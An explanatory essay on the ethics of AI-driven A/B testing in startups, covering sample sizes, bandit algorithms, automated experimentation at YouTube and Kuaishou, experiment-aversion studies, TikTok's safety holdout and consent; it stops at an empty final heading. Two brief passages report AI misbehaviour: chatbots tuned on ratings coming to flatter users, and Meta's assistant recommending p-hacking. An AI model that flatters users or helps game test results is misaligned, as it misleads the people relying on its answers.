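# The ethics of AI-driven experiments on customers: consent, manipulation and fairness in startups

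## How companies test changes on their customers, and what AI alters

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares what they do. The versions might differ in the wording of a button, the order of search results or the price of a subscription. Online firms adopted the method because a website can show different visitors different things and record every click that follows. Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each run more than ten thousand such tests a year, according to *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year* (Thomke, 2020). Startups run them too, on a smaller scale.

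Customers seldom know they are part of these tests. For most of the method's history, employees thought up the changes, built them and read the results. Software now does a growing share of that work. In AI-driven experiments, it generates the versions, assigns users to them or decides which to keep, with little or no human approval of each step. A company's obligations to the people it tests on depend partly on how these systems operate, especially on how many users get the worse version and whether anyone would notice if it was hurting them.

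### From hypothesis to decision

A test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, shows the steps. In 2012 an employee proposed lengthening ad headlines by moving up text from the line below. The idea waited in a queue for more than six months until a developer coded it, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) recount in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their handbook on online experiments. The hypothesis was, in effect, that longer headlines would increase ad revenue.

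Bing then showed the long headlines to a random selection of users, while the rest, the control group, kept the old ones. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same proportions of heavy users, bargain hunters and people with slow phones, so a difference in behaviour must come either from the headlines or from chance. Each user normally stays in the same group on every visit.

The company next chooses a metric, the measurement that decides which version wins. Bing weighs revenue against signs of user satisfaction, such as how often people come back, because a search engine could always earn more in the short term by showing more ads. Many companies also set guardrail metrics, measures of harm that stop a test or block a launch if they worsen past a set limit. In the headline test, revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the measures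 of user experience barely changed.

To rule out luck, analysts calculate how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur if the change did nothing. If the answer is less than 5%, they conventionally call the result statistically significant. By that standard, about one in twenty A/A tests, in which a firm splits its users into two groups and shows both the same page, will report a difference. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, recommend running A/A tests regularly to check that the testing system works.

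The company then launches the change, drops it or tests again. Some companies keep a holdout, a control group that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved, to see whether the gain lasts. Most changes tested on users do not help even the company. At Microsoft, only a third of tested ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu put the rate at 10% to 20% for heavily tuned products such as Bing and Google.

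### How many users a test needs

For a yes-or-no outcome such as buying, a common rule of thumb is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where n is the number of users in each group, p is the current purchase rate and d is the smallest change that the company wants to detect. The 16 reflects two conventions, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of catching a real change of size d. (The exact figure is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7.) Take a shop where 5% of visitors buy and the owner wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. Then p(1 − p) is 0.0475, d² is 0.000025, and n comes to 30,400 users per group. Because d enters as a square, detecting a change half that size takes four times as many people.

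Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, apply the same rule to revenue, replacing p(1 − p) with the variance of spending. In their example, a shop with $20 million in annual revenue needs 147,456 visitors per group to detect a 5% change in revenue within a week. They call this reasonable for a small startup, and it is for that shop, whose revenue implies about 300,000 visitors a week. A startup with the same prices and $1 million in annual revenue would have to run the test for more than four months.

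Young firms therefore start by looking for big effects, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu think that even small software startups soon have enough users for that. But a serious harm can be statistically small. Suppose a startup puts 2,000 users in each group. At a 5% purchase rate, it can reliably detect only a change of about two percentage points. Suppose also that one customer in a thousand normally complains of an unwanted charge, and that a new checkout page doubles the rate. The firm should expect two complaints in the control group and four in the other, a gap that often arises by chance. By the rule of thumb, it would need about 16,000 users per group to detect the difference. No guardrail would trip, and the firm would release the page to everyone. At this scale, a finding of "no significant harm" is weak evidence that the page is safe, since the firm would probably have got the same result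 whether or not the page was harmful.

### Why startups test

Startups test because they do not yet know what customers want. In *The Lean Startup* (2011), Eric Ries advised founders to release a minimum viable product, the simplest version that real customers can use, then measure what those customers do and either continue or change course. An A/B test is one way to measure this.

A "fake door" test measures demand for a product that doesn't exist yet. A meal-delivery startup considering a vegan plan can add a button offering one, count the clicks, and tell anyone who clicks that the plan is coming soon. If nobody clicks, the founders have saved months of work. Customers who do click lose perhaps half a minute each, but they have been misled by a false offer.

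The best-known evidence on whether testing helps companies comes from *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019). The researchers followed 35,918 technology startups, founded between 2008 and 2013, for 173 weeks. They used a database of web technologies to identify which firms had testing software on their sites, and measured success by estimated weekly page views. Only about one firm in six (16.75%) ever used such software. Those that did had 280% more page views than the others, but that gap mostly reflects the kind of firm that buys testing software. When the researchers compared each firm with itself before and after adoption, the difference shrank to 46%. It fell to about 12% when they accounted for other technology that firms were adding at the same time, and to 8.5% when they accounted for each firm's own growth trend. The gains took roughly a year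 to appear.

Firms that adopted testing software were also more likely to end up at the extremes, with more than 100,000 page views in a week or with none. The youngest firms seem to have lost traffic after adopting it, although that could be noise. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, the later journal version, reports a much larger estimate, a 30% to 100% improvement after a year of use. Because the estimates vary so much, the direction of the effect is more believable than any particular size. Firms also chose whether to adopt the software, so a founder's decision to get serious about growth may explain some of the gain. Page views measure attention, not whether customers were better off.

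### What AI adds

First, AI supplies ideas for what to test. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read a web page, suggest what might sell better, and write the new text and code. Optimizely (2025), which sells testing software, released an AI agent in October 2025 that rewrites page elements, and another that reviews a test's settings. Sherpa is a two-person company in the spring 2026 batch of the startup investor Y Combinator. Its founders say their product works out what to change on a website, builds the change and tests it on its own. This is the company's own description, but it shows what small firms can now expect to buy.

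In a classic A/B test, the split of users between versions stays fixed until the end. A bandit algorithm instead shifts users towards the better-performing version while the test is running. If two versions have purchase rates of 5% and 6%, an equal split leaves half the users on the worse version throughout, and 10,000 users make 550 purchases. The simplest kind of bandit sends most users to whichever version has sold better so far, but 10% of the time it picks a version at random to keep learning. Half of those random picks land on the worse version, so once the algorithm has found the better one, about 5% of users still get the worse one, and 10,000 users make 595 purchases.

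A bandit can send most customers to the worse version if that version has a lucky start, even though the method looks kinder to customers and better for the shop. By the rule of thumb, telling a 5% rate from a 6% rate takes about 7,600 users on each version. If the bandit sends 95% of users to the worse version, the better one gets its 7,600 only after 152,000 visitors. The error will often correct itself sooner, but a startup with a few hundred visitors a day could still keep most of its customers on the worse version for months. An equal split would put only half of them there.

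Bandits and ordinary A/B tests can both compare several versions at once, although Coframe (2024), a company that sells automated website optimisation, promotes bandits partly for this ability. Bandits differ in that they shift traffic between versions during the test, which can bias the results. Kohavi and Longbotham advise keeping each version's share of traffic fixed, because a version that gets more of its users on a weekend, when people may buy more anyway, will look better than it is.

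A contextual bandit uses data about each user to choose which version to show them. If returning customers respond to a discount and new ones to free delivery, the algorithm learns to show each group the offer it responds to. An A/B test assigns versions at random, so all customers have the same chance of seeing a given version. With a contextual bandit, that chance depends on who they are, or who they appear to be from the data.

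With a chatbot, there may be no fixed list of versions to compare. Its developer can collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, train a second model to predict which replies people will rate highly, and adjust the chatbot to produce more of them. The metric then shapes every sentence the user reads. Flattering replies can score as well as helpful ones, so the chatbot can come to flatter users without anyone at the company having written or approved a flattering version. Developers also use ordinary tests. OpenAI bought the testing platform Statsig for $1.1 billion in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B* (2025). The teams that now rely on the platform include those behind ChatGPT and those that earn money from consumers, according to OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*.

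### The cost of testing many ideas

When software makes it easy to generate ideas, companies can run more tests, and more of those tests will show improvements that aren't real. Suppose software tests 20 changes that have no effect, and each test independently has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by mistake. The chance that all 20 tests come out correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false improvement. If the tests look for changes in either direction, half the false alarms look like losses, and the chance of a false improvement falls to about 40%. Customers then get a change that does nothing for them, or that harms them in a way the test was too small to detect.

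An automated system can also build on its own mistakes. *AutoLR* (2026), a report on AI agents that develop changes to a recommendation service, calls this the KEEP ratchet. The system accepts a useless change because of a lucky result and makes it part of the baseline for the next round. The record continues to show progress, even though nobody could reproduce it.

People can push an AI system towards the result they want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that Meta's employees use to retrieve and check the results of A/B tests. In some sessions it recommended p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks significant, for example by leaving out days with unfavourable readings. One employee asked it whether any seven-day period would make the result significant, and another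 wanted a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. Such searches used to take an analyst hours and now take seconds. Meta has started to audit completed sessions for p-hacking, on the principle that launch decisions should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration chosen before the test began.

The textbook remedy is a stricter threshold. A firm that runs 20 tests can require significance at 0.25% instead of 5% for each, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5% but nearly doubles the number of users each test needs. Meta has enough users for this, but a startup that was already short of them usually doesn't, and an automated tool will keep proposing changes whether or not there are enough users to test them.

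### How far companies have automated testing

The fullest public accounts come from large platforms and concern recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products each user sees. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube, built on Google's Gemini models, that propose changes to the ranking model, write the code, train the altered model and assign live traffic to it. One agent uses stored data to nominate candidates. Another ranks them once a day, chooses which to try on viewers and ends the unpromising trials. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. The number of experiments rose from between one and ten a week to around a hundred, but this count does not separate trials on stored data from trials on people.

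One of YouTube's agents also rewrote the reward, the formula that defines a good outcome for the ranking model. It added a signal for whether a viewer is actively engaging with the site, and the new formula performed better than the one engineers had designed. People still chose the business metrics used to compare the formulas, but the software wrote the working definition of a good recommendation. The gain on the YouTube-wide metric was 0.05%, which is too small for any startup to detect.

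*A/B Agent* (Jiang et al., 2026) reports that a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, wrote and tested five successive strategies for recommending products in eight days, each on 10% of live traffic. Human experts could block a strategy that threatened the technical system, but they did not alter strategies or judge their benefits. The fifth strategy raised the value of sales by 4.8%. The paper also reports positive changes on all four guardrail metrics, but the confidence interval for each includes zero, so the data also fit a slight worsening. A startup with far less traffic than Kuaishou used in these tests would learn very little from its own guardrail metrics.

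*AgentX* (AgentX Team, 2026) describes another Kuaishou system, which produced 374 ideas in three weeks. Of these, 106 passed human review, 100 reached live tests and 10 qualified for full launch. The review mostly kept experiments from interfering with each other. Of the 268 rejected ideas, 64.7% failed because another experiment was already using the same setting. Only 1.2%, about three ideas, failed because the hypothesis was weak, the result would probably be null or a guardrail was at risk. Severe deterioration on a guardrail blocks a launch, but a change that does moderate damage can go ahead after an exceptional review if the gain is large enough. The AgentX Team reasonably argues that this keeps random noise from blocking good ideas, but it also lets the company trade a measured harm against its own benefit without giving the people harmed any part in the decision.

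Other systems leave more of the process to people. The agent in *AgenticRecTune* (2026) writes the code for a live test and schedules it, but a person must review the test before it starts. AutoLR leaves decisions about both live tests and full launches to people. Daley and colleagues had expected demand for automated decisions, but found that 45% of requests to Meta's assistant were for results. So full automation from idea to launch is not yet the norm, even at companies that could build it. But at YouTube and Kuaishou at least, employees have largely stopped looking at each change and asking whether it is all right to try it on people. In a two-person startup, that judgment falls to a founder who also needs the sales.

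### Three principles for judging a test

Medicine and psychology faced similar questions earlier. In 1979 a US national commission published the Belmont Report in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The commission was writing about biomedical and behavioural research, without shops or apps in mind, so it is debatable how strictly its principles apply to a test of button colours. They are still the usual starting point, and each covers a different way an A/B test could go wrong.

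Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Researchers apply this principle mainly through informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by someone who understands what will happen and what the risks are. Users in A/B tests rarely give such consent, and this became a public controversy after Facebook altered the emotional content of people's news feeds in a 2012 experiment. The same principle is the basis for objections to influence that bypasses a person's judgement.

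Under the principle of beneficence, researchers should avoid harm and make the balance of benefit over risk as good as they can. Many of the numerical choices in a test fall under this principle, including how many users get the worse version and whether a guardrail metric could detect the harm. A test too small to answer its question does poorly by this standard because it exposes people to risk and researchers learn nothing from it.

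Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. A firm has to justify its experiments on these grounds if it charges customers different prices at random, or if its new design helps the average user but makes things worse for a particular group. Contextual bandits make the question harder to avoid because they are designed to treat people differently according to their characteristics.

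## Whether testing a change is worse than simply making it

Applying the Belmont principles means judging a test on its own. But a company that decides not to test a change often makes it anyway, so a fair judgement also has to consider what customers would have got without the test. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argued in a 2015 *New York Times* article that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than picking one version by intuition and imposing it on everyone. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to distrust a test but not an untested change.

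### The argument for testing

Their example is a chief executive who worries that some employees save too little for retirement. The company sends a letter each year about its savings plan, and she suspects that people would save more if the letter also included how much colleagues their age save. She could send the new letter to everyone, but savings go up and down for many reasons, so she would never learn what effect the letter had. If she sends it to a random half of the staff, she can find out. She can't warn them first, because employees who knew about the two letters would behave differently.

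Meyer, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, sets out the reasoning behind the example. It comes down to four premises:

1. The company may send everyone the old letter without asking them.
2. It may send everyone the new letter without asking them.
3. In a random split, each employee gets one of these two letters, so nobody gets anything worse than the company was already free to send.
4. Choosing by coin toss adds no wrong of its own.

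If all four are true, it is a mistake to object to the split while accepting either letter for everyone. Employees have not agreed to the split, but they would not have agreed to a uniform letter either. The split also provides evidence, which is useful because intuition is often wrong. For example, the education company Pearson drew public criticism for testing encouraging messages on students who used its mathematics and computer science software. The students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems.

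Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests that aim to find out how a practice affects the people subject to it, who should themselves stand to benefit from the answer. Any secrecy must be necessary for a valid result. She also points out that a company can sometimes drop a practice instead of testing or imposing it. If Facebook tuned its news feed to swing an election, the right response would be to stop it rather than measure how well it worked. A company that learns something important from a test and decides not to act on it may owe users the results so that they can decide for themselves.

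Meyer (2019) goes further in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, the slides for a later talk. She says that organisations with captive audiences, including businesses and schools, often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

### Whether people dislike experiments as such

If the illusion is real, people should object to a test of two policies even when they accept each policy alone. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters. One group read that the director would print safety precautions on doctors'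 badges, and rated this 3.93 on average. A second group rated posters with the same precautions 4.35. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, and rated this experiment 2.74.

Those gaps are about one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of study. Outside hospitals the gaps were smaller, averaging 0.44 standard deviations in six of seven scenarios. The seventh, about a basic income, showed no clear gap. In a scenario about retirement plans, 19% of participants objected to each policy and 37% to the experiment. Education and scientific literacy made almost no difference, and healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

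The participants' explanations look inconsistent. Across four of the studies, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, although the policy stories did not mention consent either. About a quarter of those who read about an experiment objected to "experimenting" on people, but only one of the 791 commenters who read about an untested policy did.

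Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that such results can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. They imagine a host choosing between a dessert with dairy and a dessert with peanuts. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert draws objections from 30%. Choosing by coin toss draws objections from 60%, because all of these guests might be served the dessert they can't eat. So the fair comparison is between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less.

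Meyer's participants had each rated only one option. The critics therefore asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each of seven scenarios, measured the correlation between the two ratings, and used it to pair up the original ratings. On this estimate, the experiments scored 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. The critics left the two medical scenarios out of the calculation because they thought the stories were flawed. In the experimental version alone, for example, the hospital director knows of two ways to prevent deaths and gives each patient just one, for no stated reason.

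The same three researchers had already run their own studies about companies, reported in *Critical Condition* (2019). Participants accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, though less strongly than the policy alone. In an Esade interview, *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Uri Simonsohn gives the example of an employer that pays some staff €5 to go to the gym and others nothing. He says people don't mind this, but do mind an employer fining staff who stay away, whether or not the fine is part of an experiment.

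Meyer's group then ran the comparison its critics had asked for. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), 1,955 people rated both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, the test scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less. The retirement test, for instance, averaged 3.36, against 3.77 for the less-liked policy. In the fifth scenario, about self-driving cars, the test scored higher, at 3.62 against 3.31. Two of the four scenarios that showed aversion had shown none under the critics' estimate, so the dessert problem can't explain all of the aversion. The other two were the medical stories, and having people rate all three options doesn't fix a flawed story.

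Participants were also more divided than the averages show. About 24% objected to the test but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the test best of the three options. In one medical scenario, 59% ranked it best, even though its average rating was the lowest.

Replications have not settled the matter. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) ran seven studies in several Western countries and found experiment aversion only in the one that copied the original exactly. The other six varied the wording and the questions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the studies varied too many things at once to tell which change made the aversion go away, and that some of the measures still showed it.

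A German experiment suggests that people's support for testing a policy depends heavily on what they are asked. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, used a real programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. When they asked people which way of running it was morally most appropriate, 39% chose an experiment over giving every household the same treatment. When they asked a second group what a policymaker should do, 69% chose the experiment. Members of a third group knew that their answer might decide what happened to 200 actual households, and 72% of them chose it. This group also had a personal reason to want data, because they might later earn money by predicting the results. But raising their chance of being invited to do so from 10% to 90% made little difference to their choices.

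The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. People asked for a moral verdict on an experiment, especially a medical one, tend to rate it lower, while those who have to choose, and who think about what they could learn, often want it. A study that varied the question, the stakes and the wording one at a time, with the same people rating every option, could show how much each affects the answers. It should also use a representative sample, which ODISSEI's *policy experimentation aversion* points out neither side's early work did. The evidence so far suggests that a sizeable minority dislikes experiments as such, and that many more people dislike experiments that contain something objectionable.

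Simonsohn suggests that companies ask users whether each version would be acceptable if everyone got it. This advice follows from the second point, and it suits startups well because a firm with far too few customers for an A/B test can still ask thirty of them.

### Where the argument can fail

Surveys show which tests people accept, but public opinion doesn't determine whether a test is right. That depends on whether the premises of the arguments about it are true.

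A random split treats people with the same claim to a benefit differently, which neither uniform policy does. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa that gave money to randomly chosen recipients. The paper reports that some of those left out thought the division unfair, and that such unequal treatment can cause resentment and even conflict. People are unlikely to resent getting a blue button, but when a test hands out something valuable, the comparison with other people can itself do harm. The third premise, that a coin toss adds no wrong of its own, leaves out this harm because it is about each person's treatment taken separately.

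The purpose of the test matters as well. Ryan Calo, a law professor, objected to the article because firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from customers. Meyer answers that her argument already excludes such tests, but that excludes a very large share of the tests businesses run. The chief executive in Meyer's example measures savings, which her employees care about too. A startup comparing two checkout pages usually measures sales, and the page that sells more may leave customers better or worse off. The claim that the people tested on gain from the results therefore depends on whether the metric reflects their interests.

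A small firm may have too few users to learn from a test which version works better. Such a test may be no worse than imposing one version on everyone, but it lacks the benefit that was supposed to make testing preferable.

Still, starting small means that a harmful change reaches fewer people. Meyer cites thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, as the reason to try risky innovations on small groups first. A startup that shows a new feature to 5% of its users for a week may catch a glaring fault, such as a payment page that charges people twice, even if it can't measure subtle effects.

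AI casts the most doubt on the first two premises. The chief executive had read both letters and could ask herself whether either was acceptable to send to everyone. When software writes twenty versions of a page and shows them to customers, perhaps nobody has asked that question about any of them. The argument does not justify testing a version that a company could not defend imposing on everyone, and a company can hardly defend a page that none of its staff has seen.

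### Equipoise

Medical researchers have a stricter condition for assigning treatments at random, called equipoise, which is real uncertainty about which option is better for the people receiving it. If doctors already know that one drug works better, randomising means deliberately giving some patients the worse one.

Individual doctors nearly always have a hunch about which treatment is better, so in 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed that the uncertainty needed to justify a trial should lie with the profession as a whole. He considered a trial acceptable as long as informed experts disagree, even if each of them has a favourite. Researchers can check for this disagreement by surveying experts when they plan a trial. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* describes a survey of 75 clinicians in Pakistan to find out whether they were uncertain enough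 as a group to justify comparing a talking therapy for young patients with usual care alone.

Patients may not find this uncertainty reassuring. In *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research*, hospital patients were less willing to join a study when its description expressed equipoise. Similarly, nearly 10% of the people who commented in the studies by Meyer and colleagues thought the experts already knew, or ought to know, what worked.

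Equipoise matters here because whether a company may give everyone version A depends partly on what it knows about version B. A carmaker may sell cars with ordinary brakes, but this becomes harder to defend once it has developed better ones that cost no more and is confident that they prevent crashes. It can't then leave the better brakes off a random tenth of its cars on the ground that nobody had them last year.

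A product team is in equipoise only if it is unsure which version is better for users. A team may not know whether hiding the cancel button will raise revenue, but it knows which page customers would prefer, so it is not in equipoise. With ordinary design changes, teams usually are in equipoise, even if they believe otherwise. Most tested ideas fail even by the company's own metric, so a designer's confidence is weak evidence that a change will help users. Meyer similarly argues that Facebook had good reason to run its news-feed experiment, because earlier studies had disagreed about whether cheerful or gloomy posts made users feel worse, and some had found no effect.

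A startup has no profession to consult, but the founder could approximate one by showing both versions to the person who answers customer complaints, a few customers, and someone outside the firm who has no stake in its growth, then asking which they would want for themselves. If nearly all of them pick the same version for the same reason, the founder probably already knows which is better for users.

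Requiring equipoise for every test would be excessive. A doctor has a special duty to each patient, and a shop owes its visitors less. If a shop suspects that its new page loads half a second faster, it can reasonably keep half its visitors on the old one for a week to make sure. The requirement should become stricter as the possible harm grows, and come close to the medical standard when a test concerns people's safety.

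### TikTok's holdout

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop users being flooded with harmful content, but it reportedly kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of a confidential company document about the test. TikTok wanted to know whether people would spend less time on the safer feed, and it ran the test for up to a year. The users kept on the old version included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022.

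He was in the control group, but that does not establish that the new version would have saved him. TikTok denies that its tests make the platform less safe for anyone. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), the company confirmed in a court filing that some tests leave a portion of users with "the original experience". It says that, like most companies, it tests new features to understand how they work in the real world.

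The company had given the safer feed to 90% of people and could have given it to the rest as well. On Meyer's argument, the holdout might at first look harmless, because the people who stayed on the old feed lost nothing they had before. But this compares their situation with one in which the safer feed did not exist.

TikTok's best defence would be that nobody knew whether the new feed was safer. Safety features sometimes fail, and a filter meant to hide distressing posts might also hide posts from people offering help. The obvious way to settle that doubt was to measure how much harmful content each group saw and what happened to the people who saw it, but the reported aim was to measure engagement. Only uncertainty about whether a safety feature protects people counts as equipoise, and a company can be fairly sure that it does without knowing how much viewing time it will lose.

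The objection to the holdout doesn't depend on what caused one death. If the new feed prevented any harm, some of the 15 million people without it were probably worse off, though nobody can say which ones. Otherwise, TikTok's safety feature did not work, and the company needed to know that more urgently than it needed to know about viewing time.

Bloomberg describes the test as one in which TikTok did not extend a new protection to everyone, but *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026), a Reuters report on New York's lawsuit, says that the company randomly selected users and turned safety features off on their accounts. Taking away a protection that people already have is harder to justify than withholding a new one, because they may be relying on it.

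The choice of metric would have mattered even more if a bandit algorithm had been assigning the users. If the safer feed did reduce viewing time, an algorithm rewarded for viewing time would have moved most people back to the old feed. A fixed holdout of 10% at least limits how many people go without the protection.

### A button that did nothing

The lawsuit's newer allegations concern Algo Refresh, a tool that lets users reset their recommendations, for instance to get away from content that upsets them. New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave a non-working version to thousands of users who switched the tool on, including teenagers and children. These users believed they had reset their feeds. According to the complaint, TikTok compared them with users who got the working version to see how the tool affected time on the site and advertising revenue.

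According to the complaint, a product manager for digital well-being objected in an internal chat, writing that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

New York Attorney General Letitia James sued TikTok in 2024 and added these claims in a sealed complaint at the end of August 2026. A judge ordered the complaint unsealed. When it became public in October, the case was still pending, and no court had ruled on whether the experiments took place as alleged. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. In September 2026, it agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million in a similar case.

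If they did, they were worse in kind than the 2021 holdout, in which TikTok withheld something from people who had not asked for it and may never have heard of it. With Algo Refresh, TikTok would have deceived people who had asked for help and thought they had received it. The false button could leave a person worse off than no button, because someone whose feed stays the same after a reset might conclude that nothing can be done, when they could otherwise have blocked accounts, talked to a parent or deleted the app.

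The A/B illusion doesn't justify giving some users a safety button that does nothing. The argument applies only when a company could justify giving either version to everyone, and no company could justify giving this button to all its users. Dietvorst and colleagues explain people's objections to experiments differently, but they would also reject this one, because it deceives users. They say that OkCupid, the dating site that told some badly matched pairs they were a good match, angered people by lying to them, not by experimenting.

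A placebo is scientifically useful here because people who press a reset button differ from people who don't, and pressing it may change how they behave even if the feed stays the same. Drug trials use dummy pills to deal with the same problem, but patients know beforehand that they might get one. TikTok could have answered most of its question honestly by telling users that their feed would reset at some point within the next three days, choosing the moment at random, and comparing those who had already had the reset with those still waiting. Or it could have compared two working versions of the tool.

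### When a company may hold back a safety feature

Withholding a safety feature from some users to test it can be justified if people who know the evidence really doubt that the feature protects users, if the test measures that protection, and if the company has no less risky way to find out. Often there is a less risky way. The company can run a new filter on stored recommendations and count how many harmful ones the filter would have caught, without exposing anyone to them. It can also release the feature to users in random order over a few weeks, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group and everyone has the feature by the end.

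The holdout should also be no larger than needed to answer the question. Suppose 1% of users see a dangerous amount of harmful content in a given week, and a company wants to know whether a new feed cuts this to 0.9%. By the usual rule of thumb, it needs 158,400 people in each of two equal groups. Each group would be about one-hundredth the size of the one TikTok reportedly held back.

Groups of several million make sense only for very rare outcomes. If one user in 100,000 suffers a serious injury, detecting a feature that halves the rate takes about 6.4 million people per group. But the company would be waiting for roughly 64 injuries in one group and 32 in the other, so it could hardly call the test low risk. It would do better to measure something that happens earlier and more often, such as exposure to the content that leads to the injuries.

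Some people should not be in the holdout. Children are the clearest case, because they are less able to protect themselves. Anyone who has asked for the protection should get it too, because asking is a sign of need. Leaving these groups out makes the results less general, so a company can't be sure that a feature tested on adults works equally well for teenagers. The company can reduce this problem by giving every teenager one of two forms of protection and comparing them.

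A justified holdout stops being justified once the uncertainty is gone. In 1986 researchers ended a placebo trial of the AIDS drug AZT early, after 19 patients on the placebo had died and only one on the drug. They could do this because independent monitors were reviewing deaths during the trial. TikTok reportedly wrote its confidential review in March 2023, too late to protect anyone in the test. By then more than a year had passed since the teenager's death, and Bloomberg's *Businessweek* had already asked about teen safety.

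A company has to look for harm during the test and stop when the feature clearly works. It should also stop when the question has been answered or the planned end date arrives. If someone in the holdout, the group without the feature, has a serious incident, the company should pause the test even if the incident isn't statistically significant. It can give everyone the feature while it investigates, and if the incident turns out to be unrelated, it has lost a few weeks of data.

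A startup may have too few users for a test to be informative. Imagine a chatbot company with 20,000 users that builds a feature to recognise people in distress and point them to help. To see whether it works, the company considers withholding it from 10% of users, or 2,000 people. If 1% of users without the feature would come to some harm during the test, the firm should expect 20 cases in the holdout. Even if the feature halved the risk, the holdout would need about 3,500 people to show this reliably. The firm would be withholding protection and would probably not learn whether the feature works. It should check the feature on old conversations, release it to everyone, and have someone read the complaints.

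## Informed consent and whether accepting terms of service provides it

As far as anyone has reported, TikTok never asked the 15 million people in its holdout whether they were willing to stay on the old feed. But they had all accepted its terms of service, and companies often treat this as permission to experiment. When the public learned in 2014 that Facebook had altered the emotional content of people's news feeds, the company said that users consent to this by accepting its terms, as Goel (2014) reported in the *New York Times*.

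### What consent requires

The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Information, or disclosure, means that before people decide whether to take part, researchers tell them what will happen to them, why, what could go wrong and what they could choose instead. Comprehension means that people understand what they are told. Their agreement is voluntary if nobody has pressured or tricked them and they can refuse without losing something they need. Researchers must also let people withdraw, because they may change their minds once they see what taking part is like.

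A typical terms-of-service agreement says that the company may use customers' information to improve its services. It does not mention any tests or risks, and it covers only the use of data. A customer who lets a company record which posts she reads has not, by doing so, agreed to let it remove some of them to see how she reacts.

Felten (2015), in *Privacy and A/B Experiments*, shows why the difference between observing users and experimenting on them matters, using an imaginary social network whose users can post only "Happy" or "Sad". The company can observe that Alice tends to be sad when her friend Bob is, but the cause may be something they share, such as rainy weather. If it shows her a false "Sad" from Bob on randomly chosen days, it starts to learn whether Bob's mood changes hers, and so how easily the company could change it. Alice knew that she was revealing her mood, but she had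 no way of knowing that she was also revealing how others could influence it.

Hardly anyone reads terms of service, so clicking to accept them does not show that a user understands them. A company can find out what its users understand by asking them.

Whether acceptance is voluntary depends on the service. A customer who dislikes the terms of a new meal-delivery app can order from another one, but Felten points out that other people need a particular service for their job or to keep an eye on their children. Acceptance is more voluntary at most startups than at Facebook because few people depend on them. Startups that sell software to employers are an exception, since the manager accepts the terms and the staff become the test subjects.

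Users can withdraw from an experiment by closing their accounts, but then they lose access to the service. They can't withdraw from a single test if they don't know it exists.

Companies can argue that users give implied consent when they know a service runs a certain kind of experiment and use it anyway. Felten accepts this reasoning for users who really do know and are free to leave. But the company usually can't tell which users meet both conditions, and a random sample will include some who have consented in this sense and some who haven't.

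### Facebook's emotion study

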